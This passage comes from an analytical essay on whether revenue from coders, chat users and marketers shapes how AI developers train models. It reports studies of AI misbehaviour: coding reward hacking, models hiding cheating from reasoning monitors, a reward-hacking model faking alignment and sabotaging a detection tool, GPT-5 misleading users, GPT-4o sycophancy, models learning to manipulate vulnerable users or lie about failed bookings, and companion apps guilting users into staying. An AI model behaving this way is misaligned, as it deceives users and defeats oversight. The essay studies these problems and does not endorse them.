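| September 2025 | Claude Code's run rate passes $500 million | GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding agents |
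| November 2025 | Claude Code's run rate reaches $1 billion | |
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2, promoted for professional work and coding |
| February 2026 | Claude Code's run rate reaches $2.5 billion | |
| March 2026 | | Managers tell staff to concentrate on coding and business products |
| August 2026 | | Business revenue overtakes consumer revenue |

OpenAI had an early lead in coding but for a while did little with it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. OpenAI withdrew Codex four months after ChatGPT's launch, when consumers were driving the company's growth. Its new coding agent appeared three months after the preview of Claude Code, a rival product, and may have been partly a response to it.

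Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 under pressure from Google and Anthropic, less than a month after GPT-5.1. OpenAI emphasised the model's results on coding, mathematics, and professional tasks in law, accounting and finance. Consumers still supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The following March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff to set aside side projects and focus on coding and business users. OpenAI announced the end of its Sora video app that month.

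OpenAI's business revenue did not overtake its consumer revenue until five months after Simo's instruction, so its customer mix at the time is a poor explanation for its turn toward coding. The money it hoped to earn is a better one, especially since Anthropic had already shown how much programmers would spend.

### Did the training come before the money?

Anthropic's early revenue was too small to pay for its training. According to Huxiu, the company spent roughly $430 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, or 1,056% of its $41 million revenue. Those costs equaled 160% of revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. They include running models for customers as well as training them, so the gap between training costs and revenue was smaller than the totals suggest. Even so, investors financed the models that first attracted large numbers of programmers.

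Reverse causation is possible here, because training a model to code better can bring in coding revenue. Suppose a developer improves its coding model in January, programmers sign up in March because of the improvement, and by December coding makes up most of its revenue. Someone who saw only December's accounts and a list of that year's coding tests might wrongly conclude that programmers' money had caused the training. Claude Code's growth from nothing to a $2.5 billion run rate in a year followed at least eight months of published progress in coding, beginning with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

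Investors may still have backed coding because they expected it to sell, as pharmaceutical companies research drugs for markets that will exist years later. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. If that is right, Anthropic chose its customers before it earned most of its revenue, and that choice probably affected how it trained its models.

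Once coding revenue arrived, it gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep focusing on code. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that Anthropic held 54% of the enterprise coding market and argued that Claude Code protects the company from competitors more than any test score does. But programmers can still switch to a competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to problems with model quality, saying that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the slowdown is only suggestive evidence that model quality affects revenue. If model quality did slow growth, Anthropic would likely put more effort into fixing whatever its largest customers were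 complaining about.

The best evidence that customers changed how Anthropic trains its models is the February 2025 launch announcement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In it, Anthropic said it had put less weight on math and programming competition problems and more on the kinds of work that businesses gave its models. Anthropic already had business customers at the time, but Claude Code had not yet earned anything.

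### Reasons to train on code without coding customers

Developers with very different sources of income have used automatic scoring, so a company does not need coding revenue to find the method worthwhile. The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had little revenue from programmers when it built R1-Zero, an experimental model described in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, using automatic rules to score the answers. The model's success rate on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

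Ease of scoring cannot explain everything, though. Competition problems are the easiest to score because they are short and have definite answers, yet Anthropic moved away from them in 2025. Coding tests have since moved toward changes to whole projects and whether the result is tidy enough to accept. Both are harder to grade, so customers' needs explain the shift better than ease of scoring does. Automatic scoring probably accounts for much of the attention to code in general, and paying customers for some of the change in what kind of coding models practise.

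Developers also want AI that can do AI research, much of which is writing code and running experiments. In October 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an automated research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the same aim the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic plans for Claude to help build better versions of itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot achieve this.

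Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing the prospectus, put the figure at 90% in October.

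Research has sped up much less than coding. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that makes models improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's assessment changed. In an August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

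An eightfold increase in code alongside a speed-up of at most about twofold suggests that writing code is no longer the main limit on Anthropic's research. Experiments still need computing power, and someone has to choose them. The comparison is rough, because the quantity of code is a poor measure of its value. But it also weakens the idea that faster research had already justified the investment in coding skill. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, the year Claude Code took off. Customers were already paying that year, while the research benefit was still more expected than realized.

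Employees' own use of the tools is another influence, and it would exist even without paying customers or a plan to automate research. Claude Code began as an internal tool, and a programmer who runs into its faults may work near the people who train it, or be one of them. Staff at AI developers write far more code than advertising copy, so they will notice a coding fault much sooner than a decline in the model's advertising copy. This must have some effect on training, but outsiders can't separate it from the research motive, because many of the same people want better tools for the same work.

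The table compares how well each explanation fits the dates.

| Explanation | What fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paid for code | Anthropic's move toward business tasks in 2025; its reliance on coding since | Codex in 2021; OpenAI's turn while consumers still supplied most revenue |
| Code is easy to score | o1; DeepSeek's R1-Zero | The move to coding tasks that are harder to score |
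| Developers want AI that does AI research | Both companies' stated aims | The attention to office work |
| Staff use the tools | Claude Code's origin inside Anthropic | OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in 2023 |
| Good models attracted coders | The order of models and revenue at Anthropic | Why the companies trained for code in the first place |

These explanations can all be true, and they reinforce one another. Training a model to code better attracts customers, helps staff build the next model, and raises scores on tasks that a program can check. Without coding revenue, the focus on code would probably have been smaller and slower to develop, but it would still have developed.

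### What happened to writing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that GPT-5.2's writing suffered while the company focused on coding and other technical abilities. At a meeting with software developers in January 2026, he was asked about complaints that the model's writing was "unwieldy", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, as Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes him. He said OpenAI had limited resources and had decided to put most of its effort into "intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering". He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

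Altman's admission is unusually good evidence that one priority displaced another, because he was responsible for the decision and had nothing to gain by admitting it. But he did not mention revenue. He thought OpenAI had good reason to concentrate on those skills, and it would have made the same choice if it wanted to automate research rather than win programmers from Anthropic.

GPT-4.5 is also an awkward baseline. It was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and it cost $150 per million output tokens, compared with $14 for GPT-5.2. Some of what users missed may have come from using a bigger, more expensive model. If so, OpenAI could have lost it by cutting costs, even without any further training on code.

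Few independent studies have measured how writing has changed across successive models. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested the creativity of 14 models with two standard psychological tests. One asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the other asks for a list of words as unrelated as possible. The researchers found no improvement in creativity over the previous 18 to 24 months. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had built mainly for science, mathematics and coding, was one of the two best at finding unusual uses. Its result is evidence that training on technical problems does not ruin creativity.

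These tests measure ideas, not prose, and they came before GPT-5.2. LMArena's creative writing ranking covers more models, but it only rates them against each other, so a model whose writing never changed would fall as others improved. Nobody seems to have published a long series of comparisons in which the same expert readers judge the prose of each new model from one developer, which would settle the matter.

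DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows more clearly how scoring for correct answers can damage writing. It became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, sometimes in a single answer. The scoring rules checked the final answer and its format, but not readability. DeepSeek then built a second model, R1, and added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered its reasoning scores, so the two aims did conflict a little.

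Training on code can also help with other skills. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI developer Cohere compared models pretrained on text alone with models pretrained on text and code. Adding code brought relative improvements of up to 8.2% in ordinary-language reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge, and raised the rate at which a model's written answers won comparisons by 6.6%. The study varied the code in pretraining, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on coding tasks has the same benefits.

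The evidence suggests that a model's writing suffers mainly when its developer neglects it, and that training the model to code doesn't have to make its writing worse. If a marketer found GPT-5.2's drafts clumsy, it was because OpenAI had prioritized other work when assigning staff and computing power. OpenAI could have improved the drafts without giving up much coding ability if it had thought the marketer's business was worth the effort.

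### Passing the test without doing the task

Code has a different weakness as a source of reward. Suppose a model has to write a function that adds sales tax to a price, and the automatic tests check it on prices of $10, $20 and $50. The model could write code that returns the correct totals for those three prices and wrong totals for all others, and it would still pass every test. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

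Difficult tasks make the problem worse. If a model succeeds honestly in a share *h* of its attempts and cheats successfully in a share *c*, then the proportion of rewarded attempts that involve cheating is

$$\frac{c}{h + c}$$

If a model solves a task honestly in 50% of attempts and cheats in another 1%, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If it solves the task honestly in only 2% of attempts, which some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought high enough for a useful training task, a third of the rewarded attempts are cheats. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so cheating then becomes more common in the next round.

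OpenAI observed this in its own training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues described a model that learned to make programs stop before the tests could run, which the grader counted as success. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught 95% of such cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

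The larger worry is that cheating at code could change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They proceeded in three steps:

1. They took a pretrained model and taught it about some ways of cheating on coding tests, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by putting the information in its instructions.
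2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones that they knew a model could cheat.
3. They tested it for harmful behaviour that nobody had trained it to show, such as deception and cooperation with criminals.

The model learned to cheat, and its scores for harmful behaviour rose sharply at the same point in training. When the researchers asked it about its goals, half its answers included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding different aims. They also had it work in Claude Code on a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts, and the versions it produced were on average 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat.

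Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other harmful behaviour was 75% to 90% lower. Permission probably helped because the model was no longer breaking rules when it cheated, so it didn't learn to be a rule-breaker in other settings.

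The researchers made cheating far more likely than normal by telling the model how to do it and selecting environments where it worked. The study therefore shows that production coding environments can produce this behaviour, but does not estimate how often normal training does. Anthropic has since warned investors in its prospectus that an error in today's models could pass into the models they help to build, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). A habit of cheating at code would be a serious error of this kind, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

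### Programmers complain too

Programmers dislike cheating as much as anyone, so coding customers can't be blamed for all of this. A company that asks for working tax calculations gains nothing from code that works only for the three prices in its tests. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet complained that it wrote code to satisfy particular tests, and Anthropic responded by measuring the behaviour and training against it. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its newly launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially susceptible to them.

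OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-5 in August 2025. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 misled the user about its work 16.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Cursor also changed Composer's rewards when the model found ways around them.

An outside test was less reassuring. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 did so 76% of the time on one set of tasks taken from real software projects. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI measured whether the model was honest about failing, while *ImpossibleBench* measured whether it would follow a faulty test instead of its instructions. A developer can make real progress on the behaviour that customers have complained about without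 fixing a closely related one.

The evidence from coding therefore supports the weak form of the claim, that revenue affects which skills AI developers work on. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for changing its training in 2025, and OpenAI turned toward programmers and businesses as it competed for their money. Neither case shows that customers were the reason developers first focused on code, or that their money influenced training more than the ease of scoring code and the wish to automate research did.

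This evidence gives little support to the strong form of the claim, in which revenue makes a model more persuasive, wordy or habit-forming against its users' interests. GPT-5.2's writing disappointed people, but OpenAI could not expect to earn more from clumsy prose. Reward hacking harmed the customers whose money was supposed to be steering the training, and their complaints gave developers a reason to reduce it. That pressure depends on someone reading the code. A company that accepts whatever passes its tests can't tell a cheat from a real solution when it pays, and may not find out until the software fails.

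## Does competing for chat users train models to please and to hold attention?

A programmer can run a model's code and complain if it fails. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend has no such check, and may judge the answer mainly by how it feels to read. A developer that trains a model on those judgments, or releases whichever version brings people back most often, could unintentionally produce a flattering model. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT.

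### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In post-training, OpenAI combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

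An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal gives them 5 and 9. If the ratings signal has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

$$6(1-w) + 9w > 8(1-w) + 5w$$

The flattering answer comes out ahead when *w*, the weight on signals like the ratings, is above one third. If three separate changes each moved 15% of the weight to such signals, any one of them would leave the frank answer ahead, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually uses.

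The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who talk to each new model before release thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite a few testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

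OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In the meantime, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, in a product that 500 million people used each week.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The second describes the ratings signal as an addition. Both could be true if earlier models had learned from the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the update to be the first to add a reward based on ratings, and thought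 using thumbs-up data at all was risky. If OpenAI had used the ratings safely for a long time, the mistake was probably the weight it gave them.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, take testers' impressions more seriously, offer some new models to volunteers first, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

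Neither account mentions revenue. But the New York Times reported in November 2025 that the flattering version had won its A/B test because people who used it were more likely to come back each day. This is close to the evidence the strong form of the claim needs, but OpenAI probably did not know how bad the model was. It had only a warning from some testers, and it gave up the extra usage within days of finding out.

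### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Subscribers did not get the withdrawn April version back, and many of them may have wanted GPT-4o's warmth or its prose more than its praise. Still, OpenAI quickly changed a model's personality after customers asked it to.

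OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, over the objections of people who were attached to it. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Only subscribers could choose it, so its share among them was larger, but still too small for their cancellations to have threatened the company's revenue.

### Rewarding long conversations

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, openly tried to make a chatbot more engaging. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on records of what users did after each reply. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to every message, and the reward model picked the one to send. They did not retrain the chatbot, which ran on GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's, but choosing replies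 this way pushes behaviour in the same direction as training on the same reward.

The team compared three reward models. One favoured replies that would keep the user chatting, another replies that the user would not ask the chatbot to rewrite, and the third combined both criteria. Each was tested on a separate group of new users for 30 days, while a control group used the chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the change relative to the control group.

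| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best of these reward models would have raised that to 13. Favouring replies that people did not want rewritten barely lengthened conversations, but it kept about twice as many extra users as favouring longer chats. A company that depends on renewals would therefore be making a mistake if it trained only for time spent. The result gives some support to the argument that people stay because a product is good, although on a companionship app a good reply may just be one that pleases the user.

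Users' ratings were less useful to Chai than their behaviour. Users gave the top score of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model built to identify four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

Average results can hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated the reply. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but hit an error that the user could not see.

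Within a few rounds, training on user ratings taught the model to encourage harmful plans when users rewarded encouragement. When a booking failed, the trained model often claimed it had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them, while treating everyone else well. To illustrate with invented scores, if encouragement gained a point from an exploitable user and lost a point from anyone else, a model that encouraged everybody would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user. A model that encouraged only the exploitable users would average 0.02. The group's small size therefore gives hardly any protection once a model can tell who belongs to it.

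Safety training and filtering helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but steered more users away from booking, a behaviour the filter was worse at catching. The trained models often passed standard tests of sycophancy.

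These users were simulated, and their descriptions made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than they might be in real life. The team found similar behaviour in newer models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are now old too. The experiment explains why a chatbot could satisfy most of its users, do well in an A/B test and still harm some of them, especially if it retains what they have told it. It does not show that any company has trained a model that targets vulnerable people.

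### What flattering answers do to the people who like them

Real people also reward flattery, at least in what they say afterwards. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

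Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and, in the two studies for which Cheng and colleagues give a percentage, said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. But in the live chats, flattery left people 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

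The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. People might have liked a kind answer that disagreed with them nearly as much as a flattering one. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models trained to improve people's well-being, similarly distinguishes reassuring someone from endorsing what they believe. Someone frightened by a delusion may need reassurance, but a model that learns from quick approval can easily endorse the delusion as well.

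A more recent experiment added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the October 2026 study, in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

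People typed more words to the challenging chatbot but had a stronger wish to return to the agreeable one, so which chatbot is more "engaging" depends on what a developer measures. Developers who sell subscriptions have good reason to care more about whether people return.

Making a model less agreeable can be easy. Lee also describes simulations at Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut replies that supported a delusion by 73.8%. But a developer must still decide whether to accept lower ratings from some users.

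### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. They are a useful extreme case because their business depends on attachment far more than ChatGPT's does. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user 200 times on each of six popular apps. Each time, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

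On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt, a hint of something they would miss, or a refusal to let them go. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies did this. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it is the company behind the published experiments on longer conversations.

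De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion then sent one of six replies. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who read a plea that the companion existed only for them stayed 42 seconds.

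Few of these users seem to have stayed because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other replies, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of users who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

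Manipulative goodbyes are a risky way to keep customers because people notice and resent them. Flattery is harder to notice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so the flattery gave them no reason to leave. Competition could therefore discourage manipulative goodbyes and still reward flattery.

The study of goodbyes cannot separate training from other causes. A companion may cling to the user because its developer trained the model to do so, because of the app's instructions, or because a user gave the character a clinging personality. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop that could start from any of these causes, in which a companion's constant presence makes people rely on it more emotionally, which leads them to keep it present.

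### What companies ask their staff to improve

Internal documents are better evidence of a company's intentions. OpenAI's strategy paper for ChatGPT in the first half of 2025 became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. It described a plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that would know its user and help with almost any task on a computer. It also said that OpenAI had more freedom in what it built because it did not depend on advertising at the time. The plan does not require flattery, but users would find it hard to leave an assistant that knows them well.

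The pressure to grow was more obvious by the end of 2025. The New York Times reported that in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, as Google's Gemini gained on ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects in order to improve ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, his memo called for better use of "user signals", which include the one-click ratings that had contributed to the GPT-4o episode.

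That memo is the best evidence that competition for chat users affected how OpenAI planned to train its models, but it does not show that the models became more sycophantic. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so ratings can help a developer find real mistakes. OpenAI had also promised, by the time of the memo, to test for sycophancy before each release.

Two rivals have reportedly made more direct attempts to hold attention. The Washington Post reported in early 2026 that Musk had pushed xAI's staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to bring people back by messaging them first to follow up on earlier conversations. Neither company got most of its money from chat subscriptions. Companies can evidently pursue usage before they earn much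 from it, perhaps because they expect revenue later or want to catch up with ChatGPT.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got done what they came to do, not by time spent or clicks. It argued that people who get real help will keep subscribing. This is believable, because long chats with subscribers cost OpenAI money and most people use ChatGPT for practical help.

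But in the same statement OpenAI said it looked at whether people returned each day, week or month, as a sign that the product was useful. A return rate does not distinguish useful chatbots from flattering ones. The flattering GPT-4o had done well on this kind of measure, according to the New York Times.

Even small changes in that rate are worth a lot. If a share *s* of subscribers renews each month, the average subscription lasts

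$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

months. At a renewal rate of 90% this is 10 months, and at 91% it is about 11.1. On a $20 plan, the extra percentage point would bring in about $22 more per subscriber. A developer that finds such a gain in an A/B test would need a good measure of harm, and someone with the authority to act on it, to turn the gain down.

### Do developers that rely on consumers make more sycophantic models?

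If consumer revenue pushes models toward flattery, OpenAI's models should flatter more than those of Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an older test, allows a rough comparison. It uses 660 requests designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and three language models judge the answers. The six kinds include sycophancy and "user retention", which means trying to form a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is.

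The table averages their results for each developer's models, all of them now several generations old.

| Developer (models tested) | Main source of revenue | Sycophancy | User retention | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (4) | Businesses | 3% | 64% | 33% |
| Google (3) | Advertising | 12% | 84% | 52% |
| OpenAI (4) | Consumers | 15% | 80% | 53% |
| Meta (1) | Advertising | 24% | 97% | 61% |
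| Mistral (2) | Businesses | 28% | 79% | 58% |

Anthropic's position fits the prediction, but Mistral, another developer that sells mainly to businesses, had the highest rate of sycophancy. Its two models were small, and anyone could download them, so they may have had less training in good behaviour than the others. Models from the same company also differed widely. Claude 3 Opus tried to befriend the user in 84% of the relevant tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 41%, a wider gap than between any two developers in the table.

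Five developers are too few to settle the question, even when the results fit the expected pattern. If revenue had no effect, Anthropic would still have a one in five chance of coming out lowest. Even if both business-funded developers had come out below the other three, there would have been a one in ten chance of that happening by luck. Testing more models from the same companies hardly helps, because each company's models share data, methods and staff. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but all eleven come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

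*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the broadest current comparison, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. It measured whether a model offered more considerations for or against what a person was already inclined to do. Every model favoured the person's inclination, and all of them on average agreed with people and flattered them. Some of these companies have very different customers, so consumer revenue cannot be the only cause of this behaviour and is probably not the main one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training exaggerates human judges' liking for agreement, which is plausibly a cause the models share.

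Consumer revenue could still make the tendency stronger. In the same comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the OpenAI models in the study's main experiment, were on average more sycophantic than 73.5% of the 102 other models. This is what we'd expect if chat revenue encouraged sycophancy, since OpenAI has the largest chat business. But the result covers only two models from one company, and one of them, GPT-4o, was known for sycophancy.

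The trend over time fits the theory less well. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no increase in sycophancy among newer models, although competition for chat users had become much fiercer. Developers' efforts against sycophancy may have offset the competitive pressure, or that pressure may be weak. The tests may also have missed some of the sycophancy that chat users see, because they ran through the API, without the memory and standing instructions that come with a chat product. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

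*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that work with images as well as text, found Grok 4.2 more sycophantic than Google's Gemini 3 Flash in single exchanges, often by a factor of about two, though the order reversed on some other measures. The reports about xAI's usage goals may make Grok relevant here, but neither xAI nor Google relies mainly on chat subscriptions for revenue, so the difference is better evidence of how the two companies train their models than of how their paying customers affect that training.

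A company's attitudes could also explain both who its customers are and how its models behave. Kran and colleagues attribute Anthropic's low rates to its emphasis on safety, and the same emphasis may have helped it win business customers, who have more to lose from an unreliable model. In that case, Anthropic's models would flatter less even if it had millions more consumers.

Following one developer as its customers change would avoid this problem. OpenAI is a good candidate because its business revenue grew much faster than its consumer revenue in 2026. If reliance on consumer revenue makes models more sycophantic, OpenAI's later models should become less sycophantic relative to those of developers whose customers stayed the same. This test assumes that OpenAI's other efforts against sycophancy did not change, but they probably did, because it had been working on the problem since the GPT-4o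 episode. OpenAI could help by publishing the sycophancy scores of the versions it rejected next to their A/B results, which would show how often users preferred the more flattering model and how often OpenAI released it anyway.

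## Do marketers and advertisers push models toward persuasion?

A flattering chatbot pleases its user, but marketers usually want to change what other people do, such as which water bottle a shopper buys. Their money could lead to more persuasion by AI in three ways, only one of which changes the model.

A developer could train a model to persuade by rewarding it when readers buy a product or change their minds. This would affect everyone who uses the model, including people who want a neutral answer. A business could instead instruct an ordinary model to sell, which leaves the model unchanged and affects only that business's customers. Or a developer could sell advertisements that appear beside a chatbot's answers, which doesn't require changing the answers or the model.

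### Training on sales and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learn when trained to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product from Amazon and wrote competing pitches for it. GPT-4o mini played 20 shoppers with different personalities, who compared the pitches and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the pitch most shoppers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments.

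The simulated shoppers then compared pitches from the trained and untrained models for 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation, such as a claim that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description named no material.

| Model and what it learned from | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
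| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

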